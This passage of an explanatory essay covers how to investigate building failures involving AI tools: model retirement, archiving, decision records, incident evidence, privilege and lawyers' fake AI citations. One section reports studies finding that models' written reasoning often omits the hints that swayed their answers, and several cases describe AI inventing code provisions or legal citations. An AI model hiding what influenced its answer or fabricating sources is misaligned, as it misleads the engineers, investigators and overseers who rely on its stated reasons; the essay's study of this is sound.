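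The material around the model changes too, so a tool that searches a code library in 2034 will probably find newer editions than it did in 2026. The supplier may also have updated the model without changing its name, and even researchers can find this hard to detect. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated a 2025 experiment on the model DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8 percent, while the earlier team had reported 39 percent. He lists a model update, different prompts and different scoring as possible explanations, but can't tell how much each contributed.

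### Retired models and fifty-year buildings

Engineers commonly design ordinary buildings for a working life of 50 years, but AI suppliers withdraw models after a year or two. OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that the version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025 would shut down on 11 December 2026. If an engineer had used it to draft the TB-07 calculation in September 2026, the model would be gone three months later, almost three years before the building was completed.

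People who use a model through a chat product can lose access to it even sooner. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026 but stayed available to developers through OpenAI's programming interface (API). Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives developers who use Claude Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's own API 60 days' notice, from 23 November 2026.

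| Model | Date of version | Withdrawal | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT | November 2025 | March 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's API | November 2025 | January 2027 | 15 months |
| GPT-5 on OpenAI's API | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 on OpenAI's API | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 months |
| GPT-4o on OpenAI's API | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 months |

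OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires faster action, but preview models may get only about two weeks. A variant that a firm has trained from an OpenAI model becomes unavailable when the original is withdrawn. OpenAI is also closing its service for storing reusable prompts on 30 November 2026 and tells developers to move the text into their own software. A design office that kept its beam template only on that service would lose part of the evidence when it closes.

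A firm has three main ways to prepare for this:

| Remedy | What it allows | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Archive an open-weight model | Rerunning the model on the firm's own computers, even decades later | Needs the old software, suitable hardware and the old code library |
| Use a fixed version of a supplier's model | Rerunning the same version, and protection from silent updates | Ends when the supplier retires the version |
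| Store the outputs | Reading what the tool produced, for as long as the file survives | Can't show what the tool would have done with different inputs |

An *open-weight* model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Storing them is fairly cheap. GPT-OSS-120B's 117 billion parameters would take up around 60 gigabytes at half a byte each. Getting the model to run in 2044 could be much harder than keeping the file.

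Suppliers may also be able to bring a retired model back. In *Deprecation commitments*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It could then run an old model again, but it doesn't guarantee anyone access. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. A small design firm shouldn't count on either option.

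Project records should include at least the AI's outputs for any safety-critical decision, and fixed model versions are worth using wherever the supplier offers them. Archiving the model itself is probably excessive for a beam that an engineer can recalculate, but it makes more sense for a camera system, where the investigator may need to test the model.

### Can a model's stated reasons serve as evidence?

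Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and call it *faithful* if it mentions what actually influenced the answer. An investigator who finds a chain of thought in the log for TB-07 may treat it as an account of why the tool used 60, even if it is not faithful.

Young's experiment tests this with multiple-choice questions. A model answers each question once without a hint, then again with one that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, a second AI model judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which the model switched its answer.

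The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it. Another way of scoring the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent, so the exact figures are uncertain. A few switches may also have happened by chance rather than because of the hint.

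Hints that resemble ordinary office conversation appeared least often in the model's reasoning. When the prompt attributed the wrong answer to the model itself in an earlier chat, the reasoning included this hint only 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 53.9 percent when the prompt attributed the answer to a Stanford professor. An engineer who types "we used 60 on the last block" is giving the model a similar hint, which may not appear in its stated reasons.

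The final answers mentioned the hints much less often than the reasoning did. A simple keyword search found them in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but the prompt asked them only to select an answer, so many may just have answered briefly. Either way, a firm that saves only the answer will probably lose the more informative text.

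The model's written reasoning can still be useful evidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but also that a model can keep producing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) studies this by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether they affect what follows, and it links the role of the reasoning to the difficulty of the task. For TB-07, the written steps that start from 60 kN per metre may well have produced the 607.5 kNm moment, but they are less reliable evidence of why the model chose 60.

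An investigator should treat the tool's stated reasons as leads to check. If the reasoning mentions revision B of the load schedule, the investigator can check whether revision B was in the list of files and whether the tool passed the value 60 to the analysis program. If the records confirm both, the investigator no longer has to rely on the explanation.

Asking the chatbot in 2034 why it used 60 in 2026 is much worse, because it would almost certainly be a different model and would write a new explanation from whatever text it was given.

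### Justifying a design without explaining the model

Engineers justify a beam size by showing that the beam can carry its load. Anyone competent can check the loads, the moment and the steel without knowing who or what proposed them, and engineers have never had to explain how a colleague thought of a beam. Nobody can fully explain how a large model arrives at a beam size, but for beams this is a weaker objection to using one than some people think.

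STRUCTURE magazine's *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering* compares pairs of imaginary projects that have identical physical designs and safety factors but differ in one aspect of professional practice, such as the documents the engineer prepares. One such document is a calculation package that would let a competent engineer reproduce the design from first principles and that gives reasons wherever the engineer overrode the model. The article argues, from these imaginary projects rather than from decided cases, that the documents can affect whether a court applies the rules on professional negligence or those on defective products.

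The argument works for TB-07 because the beam's strength can be established without the AI. It works much less well for a camera system. Suppose a worker falls from the ninth floor, which supervisors had skipped because the cameras never flagged its missing guardrail. Someone had to look at the floor to know whether it was safe, because no calculation could show that, and the supervisors had left the looking to the software.

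The contractor then has to justify its decision to rely on the cameras. It might produce a test in which the system found 180 of 200 missing guardrails. That is decent evidence for conditions like those in the test. But if every test photograph was taken in daylight and the accident happened at dusk behind scaffold netting, the 90 percent detection rate is little evidence of how well the system could detect a missing guardrail on the ninth floor.

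To find the cause, an investigator could run the archived model on the original clip, then on copies with more light or without the netting. If the model flags the guardrail only when the netting is gone, the netting probably affected the result. Looking inside the model can also help. Zhou's study of excavator images found that two models distinguished near from far internally but mostly didn't use the difference in their answers. Checking only whether the answers were right would not have revealed this.

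Even for the beam, a firm with a sound justification of one design still has to test the tool to find out whether it will make the same mistake again.

### A fire rating from a provision that does not exist

Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* describes a sealed code study that cites a non-existent provision for the fire resistance of the structural frame. It suggests that a plans examiner reviewing a revision might discover the problem months later. This is a good case for comparing an investigation with records to one without them.

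The timeline below adds invented details. In both versions the firm made the same mistake, and the only difference is whether it kept a decision record.

| Time | With a decision record | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The examiner reports that the provision isn't in the adopted code | The examiner makes the same report |
| 10:00 | The architect finds that an LLM drafted the passage on 14 May, and that the field for the source checked is blank | The sealed study doesn't mention AI, so the architect asks who wrote it |
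| 11:00 | The saved output already contains the citation, and the retrieved passages mix the adopted code with another city's amendment | One author has left, and the other thinks she used a chatbot for some of it |
| 12:00 | The reviewer confirms that she read the conclusion but not the provision | The reviewer says she always checks citations, and no document supports or contradicts her |
| 13:00 | A code consultant finds that the frame needs two hours of fire resistance, not one | The consultant reaches the same answer |
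| 14:00 | A search finds three more studies that drew on both codes | The firm starts rechecking all 40 studies issued since it bought the tool |
| 15:00 | The firm sends the owner and the building department a correction, the cause and the list of affected projects | Someone asks the chatbot again, gets the right provision, and suspects the author of inventing the wrong one |

The consultant's work at 13:00 takes the same amount of time in both versions, because the required fire resistance depends on the building and the code. If people already occupied the building, this check would have to come first.

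The record mainly helps the firm find the cause and the other affected projects. It also reflects badly on the firm, because the blank field is fairly strong evidence that nobody checked the source, so a lawyer might prefer that the record didn't exist. But without it, three other buildings could keep the wrong fire rating for weeks while the firm works through 40 studies, and a reviewer who had checked the source could not show it.

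Legal 500 lists the questions staff might face under oath: what method the firm used, who applied it, and what shows that the review took place. It also points out that the proof of the failure is the evidence that nobody traced the citation, not the missing written procedure.

Accounts given after an incident can be unreliable, as recent disciplinary cases against lawyers show. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Attorneys used AI to write court filings, cited fake legal decisions* (2026), one California lawyer told a court that he had independently verified a brief prepared partly with AI. When the court asked again, he admitted he couldn't confirm that one of the cited cases existed. The State Bar's charges against him were still pending when the article was published.

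In the Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026), another lawyer received a six-month suspension for filing AI-invented material and making false statements to a court about his use of AI. By contrast, National Law Review's *Hallucinated Help* describes a patent lawyer who corrected his errors within a day, cooperated fully and received a public reprimand. The cases came before different bodies, so honesty may not explain the whole difference in penalty. The patent case is also a warning for engineers. Its false citations were to the patent's own record, and an AI tool could just as easily cite a note that isn't on a project's drawings.

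### The first day after an incident

The first job is to get people out of danger, prop the beam or close the floor, and warn anyone using the same design. After that, evidence can disappear quickly. A chat product may delete old conversations automatically, and a camera may record over last week's footage. A project team could work through these steps on the first day:

1. Stop AI agents from writing to project records, and note the time.
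2. Turn off automatic deletion, and freeze the accounts involved without closing them. Closing a former employee's account may delete the chats in it.
3. Copy the logs, prompts, outputs and drawings to storage that nobody can edit, and record their hashes.
4. Write to every AI supplier, give the exact times of use, and ask it to keep its logs and identify the model version.
5. Stop software updates on the affected cameras and machines. Save the settings, and look up the model's retirement date so that any tests can take place before it.
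6. List everyone who can open or change the evidence, and log each access from then on.
7. Ask the people involved to write down what they remember, separately and before they read the logs.

Nobody should continue the original chat to ask the AI what went wrong, because that adds new text to the evidence.

The firm can take some of these steps only if it prepared for them. AIA's sample policy, for example, has staff use firm-approved accounts and storage for any AI-related work. If an engineer used a personal account, the firm can't freeze it and may not know it exists.

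Mondaq describes a hypothetical dispute in which an autonomous hauler strikes a worker after a sensor glitch. The manufacturer argues that the contractor did not separate vehicles from pedestrians or give the system an updated site plan. To respond, the contractor would need the site plan loaded that morning, the sensor log and the update history, most of which the manufacturer might hold. Mondaq therefore recommends contract clauses that require the parties to preserve logs, alerts, updates and incident records, and to cooperate over access to them.

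### Privilege and hindsight

*Legal privilege* lets a client withhold certain communications with a lawyer from the other side. In the United States and England, it generally protects confidential requests for legal advice, and it can protect analysis prepared for a lawsuit. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, and an ordinary design record doesn't become privileged because someone later emails it to a lawyer. A firm should assume that the other side will read the TB-07 decision record.

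After an incident, it helps to keep the preserved evidence and any information people need to stay safe in one file, and the analysis that lawyers have asked for in another. If other buildings may be at risk, the firm shouldn't delay warning their owners because the warning might help someone sue.

An engineer who pastes the lawyer's questions into a public chatbot may put legal privilege at risk. Mondaq's *Fake AI Citations Strike In A Construction Lawsuit* lists privilege, preserving electronic evidence and *adverse inference* among the questions construction lawyers need to work out. Adverse inference means that a court assumes missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. In US federal courts, a judge can generally make that assumption about lost electronic records only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion may not meet that test, but continuing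 it after an accident looks much worse.

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. Once an investigator knows that TB-07 cracked, the mismatch between revision B of the load schedule and revision C of the plans seems obvious, but the approver may have seen it as one pair of revision letters among hundreds.

One way to test whether the approver should have noticed the mismatch is to give ten engineers the same evidence she saw, mixed with files from other beams, without telling them which beam cracked. If eight notice it, she probably should have too, but if only two do, the firm's procedure deserves more of the criticism than she does. The engineers will know they are being tested and may look harder than usual, so the result will tend to be unfair to her. The test is possible only if the firm kept exactly what she saw.

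### What investigators have established so far

No published investigation appears to have blamed AI for a structural failure, or an AI hazard-detection system for a death on a building site.

*A Forensic Analysis of LLM Math Errors* (Kiers, 2026) describes the closest case, a ninja course that Kiers built for his son's birthday in May 2023, relying on ChatGPT's structural calculations. The steel poles bent almost immediately. Kiers isn't an engineer, and this is his own account. He writes that ChatGPT had also given him correct answers, which he dismissed as hallucinations, so a better record of the outputs would not have helped him without someone who could tell which were right.

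Other documented cases involve text. In the Texas lawsuit that Mondaq describes, a subcontractor suing the construction company Fluor admitted using AI to research and draft a brief and to check its citations. The brief allegedly included an invented quotation from a court decision. Outside construction, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian provincial government that cited non-existent studies under the names of real researchers.

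Conventional software has caused errors in building design for years. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Safety lessons from CROSS-UK reports* includes a 2016 case in which a building control officer kept finding the same calculation error, caused by a flaw in design software. In 2017, several columns of an eight-storey building were missing from drawings produced from its digital model, and the mistake went through to construction. The officer in the 2016 case could spot the software flaw because the error repeated. If an LLM made a mistake in one run out of twenty, the pattern would be much harder to notice.

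The lack of investigated AI failures is mildly reassuring at best. Engineers have used these tools widely for only a few years, many of the buildings are unfinished, and a weak beam can stand for decades before anything overloads it. Investigations are also slow. Some AI errors may already have contributed to defects without anyone knowing, because a sealed calculation looks the same whether or not AI drafted it. Investigators could start to identify such cases by routinely asking every design firm whether AI had drafted, selected or checked any of the work.
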